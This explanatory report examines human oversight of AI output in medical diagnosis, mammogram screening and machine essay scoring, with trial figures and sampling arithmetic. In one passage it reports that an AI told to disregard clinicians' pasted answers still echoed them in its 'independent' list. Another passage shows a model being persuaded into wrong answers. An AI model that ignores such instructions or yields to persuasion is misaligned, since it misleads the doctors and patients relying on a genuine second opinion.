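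### Advice with reasons attached

An explanation should make a suggestion easier to check. A doctor given only the diagnosis "pulmonary embolism" can just agree or disagree, but a doctor who is also given reasons can compare them with the patient's symptoms and scans. The danger is that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis.

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in these answers.

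Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over the group without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the ranked list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The table gives the share of cases in which radiologists followed GPT-4's leading diagnosis. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

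| What the radiologist saw | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranked list did badly, which is surprising because doctors write such lists themselves to avoid settling on one idea too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. Doctors have to consider alternatives to write their own list, and reading somebody else's can replace that step.

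Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the AI's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list format. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis, and mainly differed by following more of the right ones. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%). The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this restriction excludes the cases where the advice made most difference.

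Citations should be a stronger safeguard than reasoning, since the doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources, described in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. 46 dermatology physicians answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

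When physicians were right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supportive citations at random, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The assistant was right 92.9% of the time when a citation supported it and 65.8% of the time when none did, so following a supported answer is a good rule, which makes it hard to drop in the few cases where it fails.

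These physicians had also written down their own answers before seeing the AI's, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but they still gave up a right answer in 15 of those 23 cases.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites two older studies with similar findings. Umerenkov and colleagues found that AI-written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not cancel the harm from biased AI advice. Explanations seem to make AI advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, so they help most when the advice is usually right.

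### A traffic light for doubtful suggestions

If doctors can't examine every suggestion equally hard, it may help to show them which ones need the closest checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. The physicians again assessed six vignettes and consulted the suggestions only if they wished, but this time both groups received errors in three of them.

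One group saw only the suggestions. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each suggestion, a percentage and a coloured light based on ratings from three AI models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This fits the experiments mentioned earlier, in which warnings reduced people's reliance on a biased AI system, and extends the result to physicians.

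The accuracy figure reminds doctors that ChatGPT is sometimes wrong, and the light shows them which suggestions to check. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes the planned rules for the light. It is red if the three models' average confidence in a suggestion is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if the average is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models are completely confident. One model's low confidence can therefore turn the light red and prompt the doctor to re-examine the case. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and the models report 95%, 95% and 40%, the average is 77% and the light is red.

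The researchers tested the two cues together, so nobody knows whether the light improved accuracy. The results also don't establish that the cues recovered about half of the 14 points lost in the first trial, because the model had changed and the second trial had no group with error-free suggestions to show how much harm remained.

A warning light can also draw doctors' attention away from errors it doesn't mark red. Suppose doctors would catch half of all wrong suggestions without a light. With one, they check the red suggestions more carefully and catch 70% of the errors there, but they check the rest less carefully and catch only 20%.

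| Wrong suggestions marked red | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 60 |
| 60 of 100 | 50 |
| 40 of 100 | 40 |

With these invented catch rates, a light that marks fewer than 60% of the errors is worse than no light. Patients lose out when their wrong diagnosis comes with a reassuring colour.

The trial probably made the rating models look better at catching errors than they would be in practice. According to the registration, one of the three was to be GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice. The researchers had inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating claims it might never have made. In a clinic it would be rating its own mistakes, and a model that has just produced a wrong diagnosis is quite likely to rate it highly. The models from other companies are a better check, but they can miss the same errors, as two human reviewers can.

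AI raters can also be persuaded to give wrong answers. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), GPT-4o switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.2% of cases when shown only a contrary opinion, and in 31.2% when the opinion came with a clinician's explanation. It would be safer to have each rating model diagnose the case before it receives the suggestion. Hospitals could also test the light on cases whose diagnosis later became certain, to measure how many of the software's errors it marks.

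### When the model does better alone

All of these remedies assume that the doctor should have the last word. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave an early reason to doubt this. In late 2023 they tested 50 US physicians on up to six cases based on real patients. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with conventional resources 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

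GPT-4 is now long out of date, and its score came from only three runs with a prompt the researchers had refined. Eight of the physicians had never used such a tool before. The lasting finding is that a doctor with access to a good model doesn't automatically do as well as the model.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to fix this in a successor trial with the same cases and scoring, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy clinicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the clinician's and to criticise both. The table shows the results beside those of Goh's trial and the earlier trial in Pakistan.

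| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| US, 2024–25 (means) | 75% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the doctor did | 87% |
| Pakistan, 2024–25 (means) | 43% | 71% | About 83% |

In the successor trial, the AI's lead over assisted doctors was no longer statistically significant. The model on its own did about as well as in 2023, so the doctors' improvement probably came from how they worked with the AI, and perhaps from their greater experience with it. But doctors with AI did not score higher than AI alone in any of the three trials.

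Everett and colleagues also found that clinicians who saw the AI's analysis before starting scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it afterwards. This complicates the advice to form one's own view first. The AI was usually right, so its influence usually helped. The same influence would be harmful with the flawed suggestions in Qazi's trials.

The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI. When clinicians went first, they pasted their answers into the system with the case, and the AI was instructed to disregard those answers. In 48% of a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses still appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should give the AI only the case.

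Newer comparisons mostly show a larger advantage for the AI. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the AI system Doctorina beat each of eight physicians on the leading diagnosis by 6.7 to 46.7 points, over about 30 primary care cases each. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians scored 15.9% on a subset. They also use a meta-analysis of human-AI combinations to argue that doctors who correct AI will probably make its results worse.

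Two of the essay's authors have financial interests in medical AI, and another comparison it cites barred the physicians from using colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The argument deserves an answer anyway, because the arithmetic behind it is sound. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *f* the share of its wrong answers that a doctor puts right, and *s* the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils. The doctor improves the result only if

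(1 − *a*) × *f* > *a* × *s*

If the AI is right in 90% of cases and the doctor fixes half of its errors, review lowers overall accuracy once the doctor spoils more than about one in 18 of the AI's right answers. If the AI is right in 98% of cases, the limit is about one in 98. When the clinicians in Everett's study revised their own answers, they improved their decisions in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. Revising an accurate AI's answers is harder, and a doctor who overrules it on a hunch will often introduce more errors than they fix.

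So a general instruction to be sceptical could make diagnosis worse. A doctor's attention is more useful where the AI lacks information or has the facts wrong. In most of these trials, the model received a written case in which somebody had already taken the history, examined the patient and decided which findings mattered. The Spanish study is an exception because the AI had only the information the doctor drew out of the patient. A model that reasons perfectly from an incomplete history can still miss the diagnosis, and the doctor in the room is best placed to notice what the patient hasn't mentioned.

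Checking the facts an AI states is also less risky than second-guessing its conclusion, because a careful check will rarely lead a doctor to change a right answer to a wrong one. In Everett's trial, the AI described one patient as having a fever. A clinician replied that the case listed no fever, and the AI agreed that the recorded temperature, 99.6°F, was too low to be one.

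## Mammogram reading with fewer human readers

European breast screening programmes are a good place to test whether less human attention always does more harm, because two radiologists already examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). European guidelines recommend this practice, called double reading. The radiologists decide whether to clear the woman or recall her for further tests, and they can refer difficult cases to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Screening finds cancer in only about five women in 1,000, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women, and many countries are short of radiologists.

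A second reader finds few additional cancers. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for every 2,300 women. They assume a speed of 50 readings an hour, at which a second reader works for about 45 hours to find one additional cancer.

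### How an AI score assigned the second reader

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a commercial AI system. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

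Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas on the image, but radiologists turned these marks on only after reading the image themselves. Radiologists made every decision, with instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to choose which group to read.

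Lång and colleagues' first report, on the first 80,000 women, gives the number of cancers that radiologists found at each level of risk:

| AI score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The examinations that scored 10 were 7% of the total but contained 85% of the cancers found. A second reader who checked a random 7% would have seen about 7% of the cancers. If the score is good, using it to choose which work to check can therefore be much better than checking a random sample.

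The score also changed how common cancer was in each group of images. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the researchers tried to use this effect. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew an image was high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. Telling radiologists that an image is low-risk is the riskier part of this plan, because a radiologist who knows that only one image in 5,000 shows a cancer has little reason to look hard, and a cancer missed then won't appear in the table.

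### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

Some of those missed cancers are later found as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Many interval cancers are too small to see at screening or grow quickly afterwards. But in earlier studies cited by Lång and colleagues, about 20–30% had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports MASAI's final count of interval cancers.

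| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (healthy women recalled) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. At 50 readings an hour, they saved about 970 hours.

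The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior to double reading for interval cancers, which the researchers defined in advance as an increase of no more than 20%. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Since 18% is below the 20% limit, AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

The trial passed narrowly, and the result doesn't prove that the two methods are equal. An increase of 18% would mean roughly one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. Ruling out an increase of more than 10% would take three to four times as many women. The trial doesn't prove an improvement either. The cancer news site ecancer reports that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

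The extra cancers found at screening also need careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up in the next two years (82 interval cancers versus 93, based on the rates in the table). Most of the extra cancers would presumably have appeared at a later screening or never caused trouble. Finding a cancer that would never have caused trouble is overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that does the woman no good. It is reassuring that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase. But *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

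MASAI also changed two things at once by giving the AI group fewer readers and better information. No group had one reader working without AI. If the older meta-analysis is right, using one unaided reader instead of two for all 53,043 women would have missed about 23 more cancers. The trial is therefore evidence for removing readings when this software is in use, but not for removing them without it.

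### Radiologists given wrong ratings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) gives a much worse impression of radiologists who work with AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

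Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. As in Qazi's trial of diagnostic advice, these figures compare wrong advice with right advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done without advice.

A newer experiment, *Augmentation or erosion?*, does include that comparison. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks while a device tracked their eyes. When the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at the images for less time in these cases. They apparently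 took a missing mark as a sign that there was nothing to find. There were only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the same mistake would be a concern in MASAI's low-risk group.

### How both results can hold

The formula for diagnostic advice in the previous section applies here too, with cancers that the AI fails to mark in place of wrong suggestions. In the eye-tracking experiment, sensitivity on those cancers fell by 32 points. If sensitivity on the cancers that the AI does mark rises by 10 points, an invented but modest figure, AI support helps as long as the AI fails to mark fewer than about 24% of cancers. In MASAI, only 2.5% of the cancers found in the first 80,000 women had scores too low for any marks. The true share is higher, because the 2.5% excludes cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast,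 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong.

The average also hides who gains and who loses. More women in MASAI had their cancers found, but a woman whose cancer Transpara scored as low-risk may have been checked less well than she would have been without the software. Dratsch measured what happens in such cases, while MASAI measured the overall result.

The two AI systems also gave radiologists different kinds of advice. A BI-RADS category is a complete answer that a tired reader can copy, whereas a risk score of 10 is only a reason to look closely, since radiologists found no cancer in 13 out of 14 women with that score. MASAI's radiologists were therefore used to overruling the software, and their review was clearly more than nominal. Hernström and colleagues report that the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall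 all but the obvious false alarms.

Readers can also overrule AI too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that a mark on an image is useful because a radiologist can check it quickly, but quick checks can be wrong. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers missed 45 cancers, 13 of which the AI had correctly marked.

MASAI's radiologists looked at each image before they saw the AI's marks, so they could compare the marks with their own impression. Their reading was not fully independent, because they saw the risk score first. They could also take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, while Dratsch's radiologists had to settle each rating alone. MASAI's radiologists were making decisions about real women, which may have made them more careful.

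Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could lead radiologists to over-rely on AI over time. There was no sign of this during MASAI, where the advantage in cancers found grew from 20% in the first report to 29% in the full trial. But 20 months may have been too short for over-reliance to develop.

### Fewer readings, with and without measurement

The MASAI researchers reduced human review in a way that would have exposed serious harm. They kept a comparison group, followed the women for two years and decided beforehand what result would count as too dangerous. If the AI group's detection rate had fallen to three cancers per 1,000 women at the first analysis, they could have stopped the trial. A specialist who stops reading AI-drafted letters also saves time, but nobody compares those patients with others or checks two years later for missed errors.

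Vejborg (2026) reports in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region* that Copenhagen's screening service began using AI as the first reader of low-risk mammograms in November 2021, with one radiologist as the second. Two radiologists still read the rest. The service had tested the idea on 114,421 past examinations, but it made the change before the MASAI trial had reported any results.

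In the early results, cancer detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82% and the share of women recalled fell from 3.09% to 2.46%, while radiologists did about a third fewer readings. However, women had also been waiting longer between screenings, which gives cancers more time to grow. Detection also rose among women with similar waits, but the increase was statistically significant in only one of three groups. The service measured its results without a randomised comparison. In February 2026, more than four years after the change, Vejborg still listed the most important outcome, interval cancers, as the next thing to examine.

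A later version of the software may also behave differently from the one in the trial. MASAI used Transpara 1.7, and Copenhagen has since moved to version 2.1. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study with Norwegian data, the newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The update therefore improved the software mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding. MASAI's researchers plan to keep their mammograms so they can rerun the analysis with later versions. This is far cheaper than a new trial but can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

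Which reader the AI replaces may matter too. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a simulation on more than 249,000 past mammograms from southern Denmark, in which replacing the first reader with AI maintained cancer detection but replacing the second lowered sensitivity by 1.5%. The difference is small, but it is relevant to a British trial. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* that this trial will include 700,000 women at 30 sites and test AI as a substitute for the second reader. A Norwegian trial with 150,000 participants is more cautious than MASAI, since it gives a single reading only to examinations that score 1 to 7, according to BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening in Norway*.

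### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

MASAI's low-risk group had one cancer in about 5,100 examinations, which makes it an obvious candidate for having no human reader at all. Eye screening provides a precedent. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a trial in which software checked 900 people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist reviewing its results. The software caught 87.2% of cases.

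In the Spanish AITIC trial, AI software cleared low-risk mammograms without a human reader, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the results for 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% with this approach. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the share of women recalled also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about 31 more cancers detected and 220 more recalls, or seven additional recalls for each additional cancer.

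According to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara, every examination in AITIC also had a standard double reading, so no woman depended on the software alone. This was a sensible design because radiologists could still find cancers that the AI had cleared. The trial could therefore estimate what would happen if nobody read the low-risk images, without exposing women to that risk.

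Some cancers would be missed if no human read the examinations that AI rated low-risk. In MASAI's first report, six cancers, or 2.5% of those found, had scores of 1 to 7. Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations in which letting AI screen out the low-risk ones would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

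In Copenhagen, the one radiologist assigned to low-risk images recalled 215 of 53,438 women, and 14 of those recalled had cancer. Vejborg reports that all 14 cancers were new or had changed since the previous mammogram, which the radiologist could see but the AI could not. In the Norwegian study, giving the AI older images made no significant difference to overall accuracy. It might still help with a few cancers like these, since a small improvement may not show up in an overall score.

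Those 14 cancers took about 3,800 readings each. According to the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, a conventional second reader finds one additional cancer in about 2,300 readings. The last human reader of low-risk images is therefore less productive, though not dramatically, than the second reader whom European programmes have long considered worth paying. The case for removing the last reader depends on what radiologists would do with the time saved. Vejborg estimates that one diagnostic examination of a recalled woman takes as long as 30 to 50 readings, so 3,800 readings take as long as roughly 75 to 125 examinations. If women with suspicious findings are waiting weeks for an examination, doing more of them may be the better use of radiologists' time.

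Some radiologists would go further. AuntMinnieEurope quotes Kuhl, who works in Aachen, as arguing that AI should read all screening mammograms and leave radiologists to examine the women it flags. Kuhl points out that algorithms don't get tired or bored, which is an advantage over people who read hundreds of normal images a week.

Replacing radiologists with AI saves reading time, but some of that time can go to following up false alarms. Researchers in Copenhagen simulated AI-only reading of 114,421 past examinations, with the software set to find as many cancers as experienced radiologists. False positives rose from 2,107 to 5,825. Vejborg estimates that examining the 3,718 additional healthy women would take as long as 110,000 to 190,000 readings. Double reading of all the mammograms takes about 229,000 readings, so the additional false alarms would use up roughly half to four-fifths of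 the time saved. The simulation used Transpara 1.7, and a newer version would save more time if it raised fewer false alarms.

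## Machine scoring of examination essays

Like breast screening programmes, US states that test schoolchildren need trained people to read a very large number of similar items. Some states now use software to give each essay its first score and pay people to read only a share of the essays. In New Jersey, software alone scored about 90% of essays in one year's state tests, according to ClassCloud, an education newsletter. Pupils still write the essays themselves, so they keep the practice that students lose when AI does the writing, but a person may never read their work.

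The software imitates human markers, who first score thousands of sample essays. The testing company then programs a model to give similar essays similar scores. Texas officials stress that their version is unlike ChatGPT because it doesn't learn from one essay to the next.

### An essay that went from zero to six

In 2025, scoring software gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS). The state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, which oversees the tests, explains in *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* that software gives the first score to every essay in grades 3 to 8, and trained people also read 10% of them. In grade 10, every essay gets both a machine score and a human one.

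A teacher discovered the errors, not the 10% check. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that the teacher, at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, noticed that pupils' scores didn't match their essays and told the principal and district leaders in mid-July. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, then reread three essays. Two scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two. The third essay had a score of zero out of seven, and she gave it six.

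The testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the department says the problem was resolved in early August. It also rechecked the score distributions of randomly selected batches. The department said the errors affected one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is an average of nearly ten per district.

It described the cause only as a temporary technical issue, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault affected one question, one batch of essays or one style of writing, whether it could happen again, or when it began. In 2026, English testing in grades 3 to 8 ended on 17 April. If the 2025 calendar was similar, some wrong scores may have stood for as long as three months before the teacher spoke up.

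Massachusetts DESE accepted no reports of discrepancies after 11 August 2025, so a teacher who read the same essays in September would have been too late to report a discrepancy. The department's *Student Assessment Updates* lists a reporting window of only six days in 2026, from 5 to 10 August. Most teachers are on holiday then, although schools could see a version of the English results in June.

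Unlike a scorer hired by the contractor, the Lowell teacher had a year's knowledge of how these children write, so a zero for a pupil who usually writes well would surprise the teacher even before reading the essay.

### One fault, many essays

A tired human marker might misjudge one essay and score the next properly. Different markers also make different mistakes, some too generous and some too harsh, so many of these cancel out in a school's average. A fault in scoring software affects every essay that meets the same condition, usually in the same direction, so the errors add up. If the condition is common in one class or school, that class or school can look much worse than it is.

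Repetition also makes the errors easier to correct. A software fault caused the zero on the Lowell essay, so the teacher's complaint led to about 1,400 scores being corrected, most of them for pupils whose teachers had not noticed an error. If a human marker had given the zero in a careless moment, only one score would have been corrected.

### What a 10% sample catches

Suppose a state test has ten essay questions, with 10,000 essays on each, and the software gives badly wrong scores to 200 of the 100,000 essays. People read a random 10%, or 1,000 essays per question, without seeing the software's scores. On average, their sample contains 20 of the 200 errors.

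Marking essays is partly a matter of judgement, so people and software will sometimes disagree widely even when nothing has gone wrong. If this happens with 1% of essays, staff should expect ten large disagreements per question. If the 200 errors are spread evenly across the questions, staff will find about twelve large disagreements per question, which looks normal because the count varies by about three by chance. If all 200 errors are in one question, they will find about thirty for that question and about ten for each of the others.

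| What staff do with the human scores | Errors left if scattered | Errors left if all in one question |
|---|---|---|
| File them | 200 | 200 |
| Use them for the sampled essays only | 180 | 180 |
| Also compare the scores question by question, and rescore any question that stands out | 180 | 0 |

This optimistically assumes that the human readers and the rescoring are always right. The arrangement in the first row costs as much in wages as the one in the second and achieves nothing. Doubling the sample to 20% would reduce the scattered errors to 160, whereas comparing the scores could remove all the concentrated errors and would require no extra reading until the problem appears.

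A sample can miss a small fault entirely. If a fault affects *k* essays, the chance that a random 10% sample includes none of them is 0.9 to the power *k*. The chance is 35% for ten essays and 1% for 44. It is effectively zero for 1,400, the number of MCAS essays with wrong scores, and a random 10% sample of all the MCAS essays would have included about 140 of them.

The department's statement to Boston.com doesn't explain why those readings failed to expose the fault. The sample may have missed the affected batch, or people may have read it before the temporary fault began. The disagreements may also have been lost in a statewide total, since 140 is a small number among 75,000 readings, or perhaps nobody compared the scores in time. Crocker-Roberge suggested that reading 10% may not be enough for such high-stakes tests. She may be right about scattered errors, which can only be caught thoroughly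 by reading every essay, as Massachusetts does in grade 10. For a fault this large, comparing the scores faster would probably have helped more than reading a bigger sample.

### How Texas uses its sample

Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score written answers in its state tests, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine scores every answer written in English. People then rescore at least a quarter of these answers, and their score becomes the official one. People score all answers written in Spanish.

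That quarter includes a random sample of about 10% of answers sent to people, according to *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's technical report on the reading tests. The rest are answers that the engine is likely to get wrong. They contain unusual vocabulary, receive an unusual score, or are among the least likely to match an expert's score by the engine's own estimate. Many of these are on the border between two scores. The engine alone scored about 72% of the 9.69 million answers that spring.

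Human scorers don't see the engine's score, so they score independently. Staff monitor both sets of scores daily. During the testing period, they also use the random sample to reprogram the engine, then have the new version rescore everything. Human scoring of some essays can therefore benefit pupils whose essays no person has read. This arrangement is much closer to the last row of the table than to the first, although the agency wrote that it wanted the human scores sooner so it could reprogram the engine earlier.

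The agency requires the engine's scores to agree with human scores as often as human scorers agree with one another, and it reported that every question met its criteria in 2024. But if the human scorers undervalue a good but unusual approach, the engine will learn to do the same, and their scores will still match. A few essays also never reach a person, because the engine gives zero to any essay of fewer than nine words. This is probably harmless.

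### What rescoring requests showed

Texans were suspicious of the engine from the start because the share of zeros rose in its first round of tests. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the agency attributed the rise to the many students who were retaking the test and to a new marking scheme that allowed zeros for incoherent answers as well as blank ones. Since the engine and the marking scheme were both new, it isn't possible to tell from the rise in zeros which was responsible.

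Texas schools and parents who doubt a score can ask for a person to rescore it. They pay $50 if the score stays the same and nothing if it changes. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports 2,758 requests to rescore reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores in 2026, about 21% of those it reviewed.

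That isn't the engine's error rate, because people had originally given 42% of the raised scores. If people scored about 28% of answers in 2026, as in 2024, an answer first scored by a person was nearly twice as likely to end up with a higher score as one first scored by the engine. The requests are therefore poor evidence against the software in particular, though they don't prove that the engine is the better marker, because people get the hardest answers.

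The rules of rescoring also inflate the figure. A review can raise a score but never lower it, and districts submit the essays they expect to gain. Suppose two equally careful markers disagree about 40% of essays, with each the more generous in half of those cases. A second reading would then raise 20% of scores even if the first marker had done nothing wrong. The Texas judges who rejected a lawsuit by several school districts in July 2025 similarly wrote that rescoring reveals whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'" (News-Journal, *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, 2025).

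The state's preferred figure is misleading in the other direction. San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026) reports that scores changed on fewer than 0.5% of written answers in the reading tests. But people rescored only about 2% of the 3.2 million tests, and the 0.5% figure is calculated as if all the other scores were correct. The random 10% sample is better evidence than either figure because neither schools nor officials chose what went into it.

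The 2025 rescoring of third-grade tests in Texas is harder to explain as ordinary disagreement. Dallas sent in about 450 of these tests, and 85% came back with higher scores, nearly 40% of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Across Texas, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests sent for rescoring, compared with 28% for all grades. Districts presumably chose tests in much the same way for every grade, so their choices don't explain the gap. The 2024 reading test had a single essay question per grade, and if that was still true in 2025, the third-grade result looks like the concentrated error in the example above. The News-Journal article doesn't establish whether software or people first scored those essays, or what went wrong.

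A few points can matter a great deal to a student. At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students moved from failing to passing. Some avoided a remedial class, and one could stay in a basketball class. The principal doubted that parents at his school, most of whom had low incomes, would have risked $50 of their own on a rescore.

In 2026, Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests for rescoring, and 34% of the scores rose, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026). At $50 for each unchanged score, the district would have paid about $168,000, or just under $100 per raised score. The state rescored essays for free when a student was one point short of the next performance level. Other students got a second reading by a human only if their district was willing to pay for it,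 and those students were not necessarily the ones with the worst scoring errors.

Texas handles another kind of error more fairly. Each year its staff review short typed answers, such as a single word or number, for cases that the marking rules didn't anticipate. The Texas Tribune reports that in 2026 this review raised the scores of about 27,200 students, twice as many as rescoring requests did. The scoring engine had not marked any of these answers. A spokesman gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first". Once the reviewers accept a spelling, every student who used it can get the credit, whether or not anyone complained.

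### What the states gain

Texas redesigned its tests to include fewer multiple-choice questions and more writing, which greatly increased the marking. The state says having people score everything would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Even if all of that went to reading tests, it would be about $5 or $6 per test. This is not much for a score that can decide whether a student repeats a subject, but the state could spend the money on teaching instead.

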